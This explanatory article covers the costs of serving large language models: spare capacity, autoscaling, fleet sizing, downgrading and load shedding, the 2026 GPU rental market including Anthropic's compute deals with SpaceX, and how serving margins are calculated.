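The daily peak usually requires the most headroom. If traffic peaks at twice its mean, a fleet that can serve the peak has an average utilization of at most one half. Protection against losing a whole region adds to this. With three equal regions, any two must be able to carry the peak, so each needs half the peak capacity and the fleet needs one and a half times the peak:

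capacity ÷ average load = (peak ÷ mean) × regions ÷ (regions − 1)

The table applies this to the opening example, in which a token cost $0.81 on a machine that was always full. The last row adds the 85% utilization limit that Chen and colleagues use in planning.

| What the fleet can handle | Capacity ÷ average load | Average utilization | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant full load | 1.0 | 100% | $0.81 |
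| A peak at twice the mean | 2.0 | 50% | $1.62 |
| That peak with one of three regions down | 3.0 | 33% | $2.43 |
| The same, with machines at most 85% busy | 3.5 | 28% | $2.86 |

More regions make this protection cheaper. With five, the cost in the third row would fall to $2.03. But each region would be smaller and need proportionally more spare capacity for random swings, and the provider would have to keep copies of every model in all five.

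A provider can also decide not to buy the regional reserve. A fleet built only for the peak can serve twice the average load. If it loses one of its three regions, it can still serve 1.33 times the average, so it would fall short only in busy hours. Paying 50% more all year to cover those hours makes sense only if an outage at peak time is very costly. Otherwise it is cheaper to refuse or delay some requests in an emergency.

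Spare capacity raises the cost per token most for small services. Patil found that Mixtral 8x7B cost $0.87 per million output tokens at 25 requests per second and $15.25 at one request per second on the same two H100s. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes a small model that the tutoring company Preply uses to mark learners' grammar, which runs on one to eight single-GPU machines. Its cost was estimated with each machine handling 70% of its maximum measured throughput. That margin alone raises the cost per token by 43%.

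### Allowing for broken machines

Accelerators fail often enough that a large fleet always has some under repair. Chen and colleagues calculate the share of servers in working order as:

availability = 1 ÷ (1 + failures per server per day × days to repair)

Chen and colleagues take their failure rate, 6.5 per thousand server-days, from a study of large research clusters. At that rate, a server fails about once every five months, and a fleet of 278 servers, DeepSeek's peak in early 2025, would have nearly two failures a day. If every repair took 48 hours, as it might when a GPU has to be replaced, 98.7% of servers would be working, and a service that needed 1,000 working servers would need 1,014 in total. If a four-hour reset fixed every failure, it would need 1,002. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of 1,056 GPUs that recommends about 5% extra capacity for H100s.

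These percentages are small compared with the cost of the daily peak, but they matter more when many servers work together. DeepSeek's decode groups had 18 servers each. If failures were independent and every repair took two days, all 18 would be working only 79% of the time. A provider therefore needs spare servers that can join a group quickly, or software that can move a failed server's experts elsewhere.

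### Adding machines in time

Autoscaling means adding machines as traffic rises and releasing them as it falls. It can save much of the cost of the daily peak, but only if new machines are ready in time. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Models, Fast and Slow*, put the time to load a model onto a machine at Microsoft at about 10 minutes if its weights are in the same region and about two hours if they have to come from another. Until then, the existing machines have to absorb the growth:

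spare capacity needed = growth in traffic during the start-up time

If traffic grows by 5% a minute, a 10-minute start-up requires 63% spare capacity, and a one-minute start-up requires 5%.

The simplest method is to react to the current load. In an example from the paper, one copy of a model can process 4,000 tokens per second. If the operator waits for traffic to reach that level before starting another copy, users suffer for the five minutes the new copy takes to start. If the operator starts one at 3,500 tokens per second, a brief burst can trigger a copy that nobody needs.

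Jaiswal and colleagues built SageServe, which combines forecasts with the current load:

1. Once an hour, it forecasts each model's highest token rate in each region over the next hour from past traffic.
2. It calculates the cheapest set of changes that would cover the forecast, allowing for requests that can go to another region.
3. It adds the planned copies only when memory use passes 70%, and removes copies only when use falls below 30%.
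4. In the last 20 minutes of the hour, it can go beyond the plan if traffic reaches five times the forecast.

The team simulated the system with Microsoft traffic from November 2024. They measured capacity in instance-hours, where one instance-hour is one copy of the model running for an hour. On a busy day, Llama 2 70B needed 302 instance-hours with purely reactive scaling and 227 to 248 with different versions of SageServe, a saving of 18% to 25%. The version that used the fewest instance-hours made responses slightly slower, because it removed machines as soon as the forecast fell. When the team added bursts of up to eight times normal traffic, the version with step 4 recovered fastest.

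Forecasts work better for the daily cycle than for short bursts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the squared error was 58% lower for ten-minute periods than for one-minute periods. A provider can so schedule machines for the morning rise, but it needs spare machines already running to absorb a sudden burst. Without them in Preply's load test, the delay for the slowest 1% of requests rose from 7.7 to 20 seconds as traffic climbed and the service grew from two machines to five. The delay returned to 7.6 seconds once all five were running.

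### Filling the idle hours

Autoscaling saves money only if someone else can use the released machines. A provider that rents by the hour can return them, but one that owns its GPUs or leases them on multi-year contracts still pays for them, so it needs other work to run on them when demand is low.

Discounted batch requests are the most convenient work for filling spare capacity, since they can run on the model that is already loaded and stop within minutes. SageServe releases one waiting request when a model's memory use falls below 60% and two when it falls below 50%. A request that has waited 10 hours gets the same priority as an urgent one, so that it meets its 24-hour deadline. Sharing machines this way used 52 fewer instance-hours in one region on one simulated day than running urgent and delayed work on separate machines, with little change in the speed of urgent requests.

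Delayed work can even use the regional reserve, provided the operator can drop it when a region fails. In the $2.43 example, filling the fleet to 80% would lower the average cost to $1.01 per million tokens, but would take 1.4 times as much delayed work as urgent work. The simulated day at Microsoft had 1.4 million urgent requests and only 0.2 million that could wait, so delayed work would have filled a small part of the gap.

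Training and research can use far more computing, so DeepSeek moved servers to them at night. Training suits long, predictable gaps in demand because the operator has to save the job's progress before stopping it and then load the serving model again, which takes too long when demand rises suddenly. Operators can also rent out idle copies of a model for short periods. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that Microsoft could take back a copy in about a minute if the renter was using the same model.

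### A simulator for sizing a fleet

Providers have to choose the number and type of GPUs before they can schedule work on them. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (2026) calculates the minimum number of GPUs as the request arrival rate divided by the rate one GPU can sustain, rounded up. With fewer GPUs, the queue grows without limit. The paper's estimates of the sustainable rate came within 10% of measurements, but the minimum includes no spare capacity.

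The fleet simulator that Chen and colleagues released in March 2026 looks for the cheapest fleet that meets a delay target for 99% of requests. It works in two stages. A quick calculation tests many combinations of GPU type, number and layout, and discards any with utilization above 85%. It estimates the longest wait, exceeded by 1% of requests, as:

wait ≈ chance of waiting × mean service time ÷ (GPUs × (1 − utilization)) × (1 + variability²) ÷ 2 × 4.6

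The service time here is averaged over all the requests a GPU handles at once. Prefill time is added to the wait. The cheapest candidates then go through a simulation with random arrivals and request lengths drawn from real or synthetic traffic.

The quick calculation was slightly too cautious for chat, predicting delays 8% to 14% longer than the simulated ones, but it could be badly wrong for coding agents. In the case mentioned at the start, where long tasks blocked short ones at about 30% utilization, the standard formula gives a chance below one in a million of having to wait for one of the 24 H100s. But in the simulation, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 1,052 milliseconds for their first token, above the 1,000-millisecond target.

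Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding one GPU and dividing the fleet, with 2 GPUs for requests of up to 4,096 tokens and 23 for longer ones, which raised the cost by 4%. The delay for the slowest 1% fell to 17 milliseconds for short requests and 147 for long ones. In a separate test of the same fleet, that delay was 495 milliseconds overall, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The delay was shorter, at 292 milliseconds, when requests were sent to the 25 GPUs at random. The original fleet missed its target by only 5%, so a small change might have been enough.

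Dividing the fleet helped more with ordinary chat, because a GPU that accepts only short requests can reserve less memory for each. At 100 requests per second, a single pool needed 14 A100s. Splitting it at 4,096 tokens reduced this to 8, but splitting it at 512 tokens raised it to 15, because too many requests still went to the long pool. The saving depends on a sharp boundary, and in *FleetOpt* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), requests just above it took 8 to 42 times as much GPU capacity as those just below.

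Other cases involved the choice of hardware:

| Traffic and delay target | Cheaper choice | Alternative | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business chat, 500 ms | 19 A10Gs, $168,000 a year | 6 H100s, $211,000 a year | The slower GPU costs a quarter as much and still meets the target |
| Business chat, separate prefill and decode | 1 A100 and 3 H100s, $125,000 a year | 4 H100s, $141,000 a year | One A100 can handle all the prefill, though the first token takes 492 ms instead of 162 |

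Adding GPUs doesn't always help a service meet its latency target. In one agent fleet, the prefill of long prompts took 300 to 600 milliseconds, which used up most or all of a 500-millisecond target even when requests didn't have to wait. Such a service needs faster prefill, shorter prompts or a looser target.

Spare capacity can also let a provider reduce its power use when the electricity grid is short of power. In a simulation of 40 H100 GPUs, smaller batches cut power use by 30% and raised the delay for the slowest 1% from 35 to 51 milliseconds. When power use was cut by 50%, the queue kept growing.

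All these results, including those from the simulation stage, assume that requests arrive independently. Bursts in real traffic would probably require more GPUs. A provider would also have to replace the simulator's hand-set GPU speeds with its own measurements.

### When a weaker model adds to the load

A provider that runs out of capacity could switch some customers to a smaller, faster model. Sanabria's paper examines what happens if those customers ask again because the answer was bad. It treats this switching as a common response to congestion, although Anthropic has denied reducing quality because of load.

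The model has a fixed number of servers, each with places for several requests. For each AI model on offer, it specifies the power used, the average time per answer and the share of answers that leave the user dissatisfied. A dissatisfied user either asks again immediately or gives up, and some of those who give up stop being customers. The provider chooses which model to use at each moment so as to minimize:

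total cost = electricity + memory cost + penalty for delay + future profit lost with departing customers

Electricity use depends on the number of servers and how many places are busy. The memory cost grows faster than the number of requests in the system. The delay penalty grows with the square of the backlog beyond capacity, so doubling that backlog quadruples the penalty.

Retries feed back into the load:

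machine time per task = time per answer ÷ (1 − share of bad answers × share of those retried)

Sanabria gives the example of a strong model that takes 100 milliseconds per answer and always satisfies the user, and a weak one that takes 60 milliseconds but fails 60% of the time. If 80% of dissatisfied users try again, a task on the weak model takes an average of 1.92 attempts and 115 milliseconds of machine time. The weak model draws half the power, so it uses 42% less energy per task, but it takes up 15% more capacity. A provider that looked only at the cost per answer would conclude that the weak model saves both energy and capacity.

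During a surge, the switch makes the shortage worse. Suppose the service has 3,000 places and 33,300 new tasks arrive per second.

| Per second, with all places busy | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Answers that lead to a retry | 0 | 24,000 |
| Users who give up | 0 | 6,000 |
| Satisfied users | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Growth of the queue | 3,300 | 7,300 |

The queue shrinks only if new tasks arrive more slowly than users leave, whether satisfied or not. For the weak model, that means fewer than 26,000 new tasks per second.

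The problem can continue after the surge ends. If demand falls back to 20,000 per second, the weak model still keeps about 2,300 places busy because of the retries. If the provider has set the system to return to the strong model only when fewer than 2,200 places are busy, the system stays on the weak model, even though the strong model would need only 2,000.

Downgrading can work if the provider picks the right customers early enough. Suppose the weak model fails only 5% of the time on 30% of the traffic, perhaps simple data extraction, and 30% of those users try again. Moving only this traffic to the weak model before the surge keeps the load at 2,940 places, just within capacity.

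Sanabria also simulated a day of traffic for models from five providers, using public data on speed and price. Of 72 combinations of model and customer type, 14 saved energy but used more capacity. A rule that downgraded everyone when the queue grew too long exceeded the delay limit for four of the five providers. No downgrade helped for Kimi's models.

The retry and departure rates are assumed, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice. Immediate retries are also unrealistic for people, who have to read an answer before rejecting it, but plausible for agents that test their own work. The dollar results depend heavily on the assumed delay penalty. The condition under which a downgrade frees capacity is more useful, because a provider can check it against its own logs.

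### Refusing, delaying or downgrading requests

Even a well-planned fleet will sometimes receive more work than it can handle. Admission control means deciding on arrival whether to accept a request, and load shedding means dropping work to protect the rest. Both can raise the number of useful answers. Suppose a service can complete 100 requests per second, 110 arrive, and customers give up after 10 seconds. The queue grows by 10 requests per second, so after 100 seconds each new request waits 10 seconds. If the servers keep taking requests in order without checking whether the customer is still there, they soon spend all their time on answers that nobody will receive. If they refuse 10 requests per second from the start, they can answer the other 100.

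Refusals help most when they come before prefill, as in Moonshot's system. Refusing cheap, delayable requests first also makes sense, and Flex customers accept that risk in return for a discount. Strict limits do harm when a brief queue would have absorbed the burst. Cutting off an agent near the end of a long task is especially wasteful, because the customer may have to start again.

Programs tend to retry refused requests, which adds to the load. If programs in the example retry each failed request up to three times without waiting, the service receives about 222 attempts per second instead of 110. It can still complete only 100, and fewer if checking and rejecting the extra attempts takes up server time. Retry backoff reduces the extra load by making programs wait longer before each retry, for example one second, then two, then four. Varying the waits at random keeps requests refused at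 the same moment from all returning together. Backoff works well for short overloads because the retries arrive after the peak has passed, but in a shortage that lasts for hours it only postpones the load.

A smaller model frees capacity if it takes less machine time per finished task, including retries. In Sanabria's example, it does so only if fewer than 40% of its answers lead to a retry. The smaller model also has to be running already, since loading it takes machines out of service when they are most needed. It cannot use the larger model's cache, so switching to it suits short, simple requests better than an agent halfway through a task. If the provider tells customers about the switch, they can wait for the larger model instead of repeatedly asking the smaller one.

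Some customers fall back from a small model to a larger one. When Preply's small model fails or returns an invalid result, Preply sends the request to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. Celikik and colleagues estimate that checking a lesson costs about 16 times as much with GPT-5.4 as with the small model. If Preply had to send every request to GPT-5.4 during a long failure, the cost of checking lessons would rise by the same factor, which may be acceptable for a few hours.

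## 2026: demand outruns contracted capacity

In early 2026, Anthropic needed machines that it had not ordered. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth. But revenue and usage grew 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualized basis, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*.

That title overstates the growth. An annualized figure gives the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted all year:

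annualized growth = (growth in the quarter)⁴

Demand for Anthropic's models roughly tripled in the quarter, a pace that would mean 81-fold growth over a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives consistent revenue figures, with the company's annual rate rising from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later. The planned tenfold annual growth, spread evenly, would have multiplied demand by 1.78 per quarter, so after three months demand was almost 70% above plan. Even a 50% capacity reserve, held in case one of three regions failed, would not have covered the gap.

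Anthropic responded by lowering subscribers' usage limits at peak hours. A provider needs enough machines to meet peak demand, so caps that cut each customer's peak use by a fifth let the same machines serve 25% more customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that OpenAI replied by saying it would double its own limits. That offer relied on spare machines, but by September OpenAI was also short of them and stopped selling its $200 plan for a few weeks. A source also told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

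### Renting from a rival

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre built by the AI company xAI, which SpaceX had acquired in February. Anthropic expected to get more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs within the month. It used the deal to double Claude Code's five-hour limits and end the peak-hour cuts for its Pro and Max subscribers. Most of the capacity was for answering subscribers' requests, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

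SpaceX had spare machines because it had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that attributes the difficulty to network delays and mismatched chips. Those problems probably matter less for inference, because one copy of a finished model can run on a single server or a small group of servers, while a large training run needs thousands of chips to synchronise their work.

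Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2, which works out to roughly $5.27 per GPU-hour. One-year H100 contracts had cost $2.35 per GPU-hour in March, but the H100 is the oldest of the chip types in the deal.

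Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months. If demand collapsed, Anthropic could give notice and pay three more months' rent, $3.75 billion, instead of paying for three years. But SpaceX could also take the machines back, leaving Anthropic 90 days to replace 325,000 GPUs in a market with almost none to rent.

According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Musk wrote that SpaceX had requested the short contract term. When US securities regulators asked SpaceX why it had not filed the contracts, the company replied that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers because of the shortage. The exit clause was therefore most valuable to SpaceX while machines were scarce, though a glut would make it most valuable to the buyer.

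Anthropic and SpaceX kept enlarging their compute deal. Reuters saw a maximum of $84.5 billion in a September draft of Anthropic's prospectus, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). By the October filing, the maximum was $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month from December. Neither side can now give notice to terminate before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

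Google, which designs its own AI chips and sells cloud capacity to Anthropic, also rents computing capacity from SpaceX. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026).

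### The rental market tightens

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips arrived. For the 70-billion-parameter model from the opening example, the increase raises the minimum cost of a million output tokens at a batch size of 64 from 34 to 47 cents. Only companies that needed new or renewed contracts paid the higher rent, because existing multi-year contracts kept their old prices.

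SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to coding agents, open models, and image and video generation. Supply also fell behind. Memory prices rose several-fold in a year, server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Large AI companies renewed their leases on old chips, so few of those chips came back onto the market.

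By March, providers had sold out of on-demand GPUs, which customers rent by the hour without a contract. Some customers paid Amazon $14 an hour for a Blackwell GPU. Others split up their leased clusters and sublet the parts. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

Posted on-demand prices are a poor guide to such a market because providers seldom change them, so a shortage first appears as a lack of machines. The cloud company Nebius announced increases only in September, to take effect on 1 October. They raised the hourly price of an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 and that of a B300, a Blackwell GPU, from $7.85 to $9.50, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Actual rents had risen sooner. Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, put the H100 at $3.28 in early September, up 22% in a month, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아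 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

GPUs became scarcer and their rents rose during the year, but token prices fell overall, as Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Better software and newer chips produce more tokens per GPU-hour, so a provider can pay more rent and still lower its price per token. Customers also moved some work to cheaper models.

### Long contracts, short notice

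A provider cannot avoid shortages by ordering capacity when demand appears, because someone must first secure chips, power and a building. The companies that finance this want a long contract. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies dominate four- to five-year contracts, which often cover 24,000 to 48,000 of the newest GPUs. The GPUs' owner can then borrow against the contract. Anthropic's agreements run from one to 20 years, and some of the capacity will start only between 2028 and 2031, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

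Long lead times magnify forecasting errors. Suppose a company knows only that demand will grow between threefold and tenfold each year. Over two years, demand could grow by a factor of 9 to 100, so the highest outcome is about 11 times the lowest. Over 90 days, it would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, so the highest outcome is only about a third above the lowest. If machines arrive within 90 days, the company can wait to order until it can forecast demand more accurately.

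Many of these agreements are take-or-pay contracts, which oblige the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. By contrast, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

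Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years. Like reserved capacity, these contracts shift part of the risk to customers. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

### Two views of overbuying

Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much computing power, because the bill could bankrupt the company if demand fell short. Axios reports that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than overbuy.

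Contracting for too much capacity is riskier than contracting for too little. Suppose a company expects $100 billion of revenue and contracts for $50 billion of capacity to serve it. If customers buy only $40 billion worth of service, the company owes $10 billion more than it takes in, before paying any staff. If they want $160 billion worth, it misses $60 billion of sales, which is painful, but it still earns the $100 billion it planned for and can pay its bills.

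One reason to secure capacity early is to avoid those missed sales. Customers who keep hitting limits may move to a competitor and stay there, so the loss can outlast the shortage. Late buyers also have a poorer choice of machines. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to accept lower-quality capacity as OpenAI secured the best. An early buyer can influence a cluster's design, and its contract helps finance machines that might otherwise never be built. By spring 2026, suppliers could demand higher prices, longer terms and more money upfront.

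SemiAnalysis benefits from an active rental market because it sells price data and arranges some rentals. But Anthropic's later purchases largely supported SemiAnalysis's view. In April, Anthropic made a deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom for five gigawatts of capacity, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. It then agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to five gigawatts more.

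A company's finances affect which argument should carry more weight. Google and Amazon can cover a bad year with profits from other businesses, while a company that sells only AI and depends on investors may not survive one.

### A model of how much to buy

Economists have a standard model for decisions of this kind, often called the newsvendor problem after a seller who must order papers before knowing how many people will want one. In its simplest form, the buyer orders once for a single period, cannot get more later and earns nothing from what is left over. The rule is:

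share of outcomes to cover = cost of one unit too few ÷ (cost of one unit too few + cost of one unit too many)

Suppose a unit of capacity costs $1 and earns $2 when a customer uses it. Being one unit short loses $1 of profit, and having one unit too many wastes $1. The rule gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%, so the provider should buy enough to meet demand in half of all outcomes. Customers would use any further unit less than half the time, so on average it would earn less than the $1 it costs.

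Now suppose the provider also loses $2 of future business for each unit of demand it can't meet, because some customers leave. Being one unit short then costs $3, and the answer becomes 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%.

In the table below, demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 500 units. Covering half of the outcomes takes 300 units of capacity, and covering 75% takes 400.

| Capacity bought | Average number of units used | Average profit | Average profit after lost future business |
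|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 187.5 | $175 | −$50 |
| 300 | 250 | $200 | $100 |
| 400 | 287.5 | $175 | $150 |
| 500 | 300 | $100 | $100 |

A provider that ignored future business would buy 300 units and think it had done well, even though it would leave some customers without service half the time.

Short-term rental weakens the case for buying early. If the provider can always rent extra capacity for $1.50 per unit once it knows the demand, each missing unit costs only an extra 50 cents, and the provider needs to buy enough in advance to cover only a third of outcomes. If it can find extra capacity in only half of the cases when it runs short, each missing unit costs $1.75 on average, and the share of outcomes to cover in advance rises to 64%.

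Other uses for idle machines have the opposite effect. If the provider can recover 40 cents from each unused unit through training, delayed batch work or subletting, it loses only 60 cents on that unit.

| Options open to the provider | Cost of one too few | Cost of one too many | Share of outcomes to cover | Capacity to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $1.00 | 75% | 400 |
| Extra capacity always available at $1.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 33% | 233 |
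| Extra capacity available half the time at $1.50 | $1.75 | $1.00 | 64% | 355 |
| 40 cents recovered from each idle unit | $3.00 | $0.60 | 83% | 433 |

All four rows include the $2 of lost future business whenever demand goes unmet.

The example's prices are fairly close to Anthropic's. According to Forlini, the company earned a little over $2 of revenue in the second quarter for every dollar it spent on computing. Much of that computing was for research, so each dollar spent on serving earned more. If a unit of capacity earned $5 instead of $2, the provider should have enough capacity to meet demand in 80% of outcomes, even if shortages lost it no future business.

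The model treats every lost dollar alike, but Amodei is concerned about a loss large enough to end the company. A provider with that concern should buy less than the rule suggests. The model also assumes that rental and resale prices are fixed. In practice, AI companies tend to run short of machines at the same time, when extra ones are expensive or unavailable, and to have spare machines at the same time, when few others want them. Internal uses such as training are more dependable because their value doesn't depend on finding a tenant.

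### What flexibility cost Anthropic

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, according to its amended prospectus of 2 November. The company said this computing "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This spending was about half of its computing and infrastructure expense for the quarter, and Anthropic named it as a main cause of its operating loss.

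Anthropic did not disclose how large the price difference was. If short-term capacity cost 50% more, the same machines would have cost about $3.3 billion under long contracts, and flexibility cost $1.7 billion in three months. At double the price it cost $2.5 billion. That can still be a good deal for a brief need:

break-even share of the term = long-term price ÷ short-term price

At a 50% premium, short-term rental is cheaper if the company needs the machines for less than two thirds of the long contract's term. Anthropic says it intends to replace its short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as that arrives.

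SpaceX probably supplied much of it. Its largest unnamed customer paid it about $5.03 billion in the same quarter, and Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that neither company makes this connection in its filing.

The totals for Anthropic's long-term commitments vary widely, because they come from different filings and count different things.

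| Filing | Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft seen in late September | At least $518 billion | AI infrastructure over ten years | IT之家, citing Reuters |
| 26 October | At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases from major partners | Kahn |
| 26 October | $542 billion to $567 billion | Future computing and infrastructure, including capacity that starts in 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
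| 26 October | Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| 2 November | About $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September | Rijo |

Some of the increase comes from new purchases. The commitment to Google's cloud service alone rose from $114.5 billion to about $121.3 billion in the week between the October and November filings.

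Of the $895.4 billion, Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after 30 September. That is about 77% more than its annualized third-quarter computing expense, though payments and expenses are not exactly comparable. Anthropic has therefore committed to a much larger computing bill before knowing whether its customer base will grow to match.

About $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or terminable, but only $4.3 billion of that is due in the first year. Roughly $65.5 billion of the first year's payments is firm, so Anthropic would have little protection if demand fell that year. Some of the conditions depend on whether the supplier can get financing, buildings or permits, and if it can't, Anthropic doesn't get the machines. Cape Fear Advisors gives the example of the cloud company Lambda, which has to secure a lease on a facility, or $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment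 ends. Conditions like these could save Anthropic money if demand falls, but they could also leave it short of capacity when demand is high.

### Rents fall in November

By late November, some of the GPUs that companies had competed for in spring were available to rent. SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut the rent for small groups of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100. SpaceX was offering those for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, about 23% below the market price at the time, according to SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

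The price cut removed most of the premium that small customers had paid over large ones such as Anthropic and Google. SpaceX had a strong reason to act early because most of its leases are short and it expects many new chips in 2027.

Ornn's figures show how quickly rents rose and fell. The peaks below follow from the percentage falls that it reported.

| GPU | Early September | Autumn peak | 23 November | Fall from peak |
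|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.56 | about $7.80 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | $6.75 | about $9.90 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 | not given | about $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |

Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out machines (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, suggests that new limits on Chinese companies' access to NVIDIA chips in South-East Asia may add to the supply for others.

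Both the H200 and the B200 still cost at least a third more than in early September, and a few weeks of falling prices do not establish a glut. A company that leased H200s in early September at $4.56 an hour could have sublet them on 23 November at a profit of nearly $2 an hour, while one that signed at the peak on 11 November would have lost more than $1 an hour.

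## Late 2026: what the accounts show about serving margins

A provider can keep paying rents like these only if its customers pay more for tokens than the tokens cost to produce. People often argue about whether they do without settling it, because they are counting different costs. Some count only the cost of producing one more token. Others count every machine the provider keeps for its customers, and some also add the research that produced the model.

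### Four questions about profit

A margin is the share of revenue left after costs:

margin = (revenue − costs counted) ÷ revenue

The costs to count depend on the question.

| What has to pay for itself | Costs counted | Usual name for the result |
|---|---|---|
| One more token | Whatever that token adds to the bill | Marginal profit |
| One customer | All of the customer's requests, plus support and sales fees | Contribution margin |
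| Serving as a whole | Every machine kept for customers, busy or idle, and everything else needed to answer requests | Serving margin, or gross margin |
| The company | All of that, plus research, marketing and administration | Operating margin |

If the eight-H100 server from the opening example, rented at $32 an hour, is half full and its output sells for $1 per million tokens, the service loses 62 cents per million, because the rent comes to $1.62 for each million sold. Selling another million tokens doesn't raise the rent, so nearly all of the extra dollar is profit. When the server is full, the rent falls to 81 cents per million and the service makes 19 cents.

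With a flat-fee subscription, an extra token brings in no revenue and can only add to costs. The customer can still be very profitable, as most light users are. A company can make money on every customer and still report a loss if its research costs more than serving earns.

### What belongs in the cost of serving

The serving margin is the hardest of the four to determine, because the provider has to decide which costs belong to serving. The example below starts with $100 of revenue and adds one cost at a time. The amounts are invented, except for two rates explained below.

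| Cost added | Amount | Serving margin so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for paid requests, busy time only | $25.00 | 75% |
| Idle machines kept for peaks and failures | $10.00 | 65% |
| Free users' requests | $10.00 | 55% |
| Safety classifiers, at 1% of the computing above | $0.45 | 55% |
| Cloud resellers' fees, 20% on $40 of sales | $8.00 | 47% |
| Customer support | $4.00 | 43% |

The provider could truthfully report a margin of 75% or 43%, as long as it said what it had counted. It could justify leaving out the cost of serving free users by treating it as a marketing expense, since some of them later pay. Free users may also bring in some revenue through advertisements, which OpenAI has tested in ChatGPT's free tier.

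Safety classifiers are extra models that check prompts and answers for dangerous content, such as help with making weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that its system needed 23.7% more computing than serving the model alone. A year later, Anthropic described a redesigned version that needed about 1% more. It screens all traffic with a check that uses very little computing and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. At the older rate, the classifiers in the example would cost $10.67 and the final margin would be 32%.

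Enforcing safety rules can cost more in lost sales than in computing. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic* (2026). Cutting all of them off would have cost $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in sales.

Resellers' fees matter because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and these sales bring in more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each company. The example's 20% is the share of revenue OpenAI has reportedly paid Microsoft. In *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, the technology writer Zitron cites a report that Anthropic told some investors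 it paid Amazon a substantially higher percentage.

The same fee can also produce three different margins. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, and the computing costs $30. The provider has $50 left whichever margin it reports.

| How the provider records the $20 fee | Revenue | Cost of serving | Serving margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a cost of serving | $100 | $50 | 50% |
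| As a deduction from revenue | $80 | $30 | 62.5% |
| As a marketing expense | $100 | $30 | 70% |

### Anthropic's first public accounts

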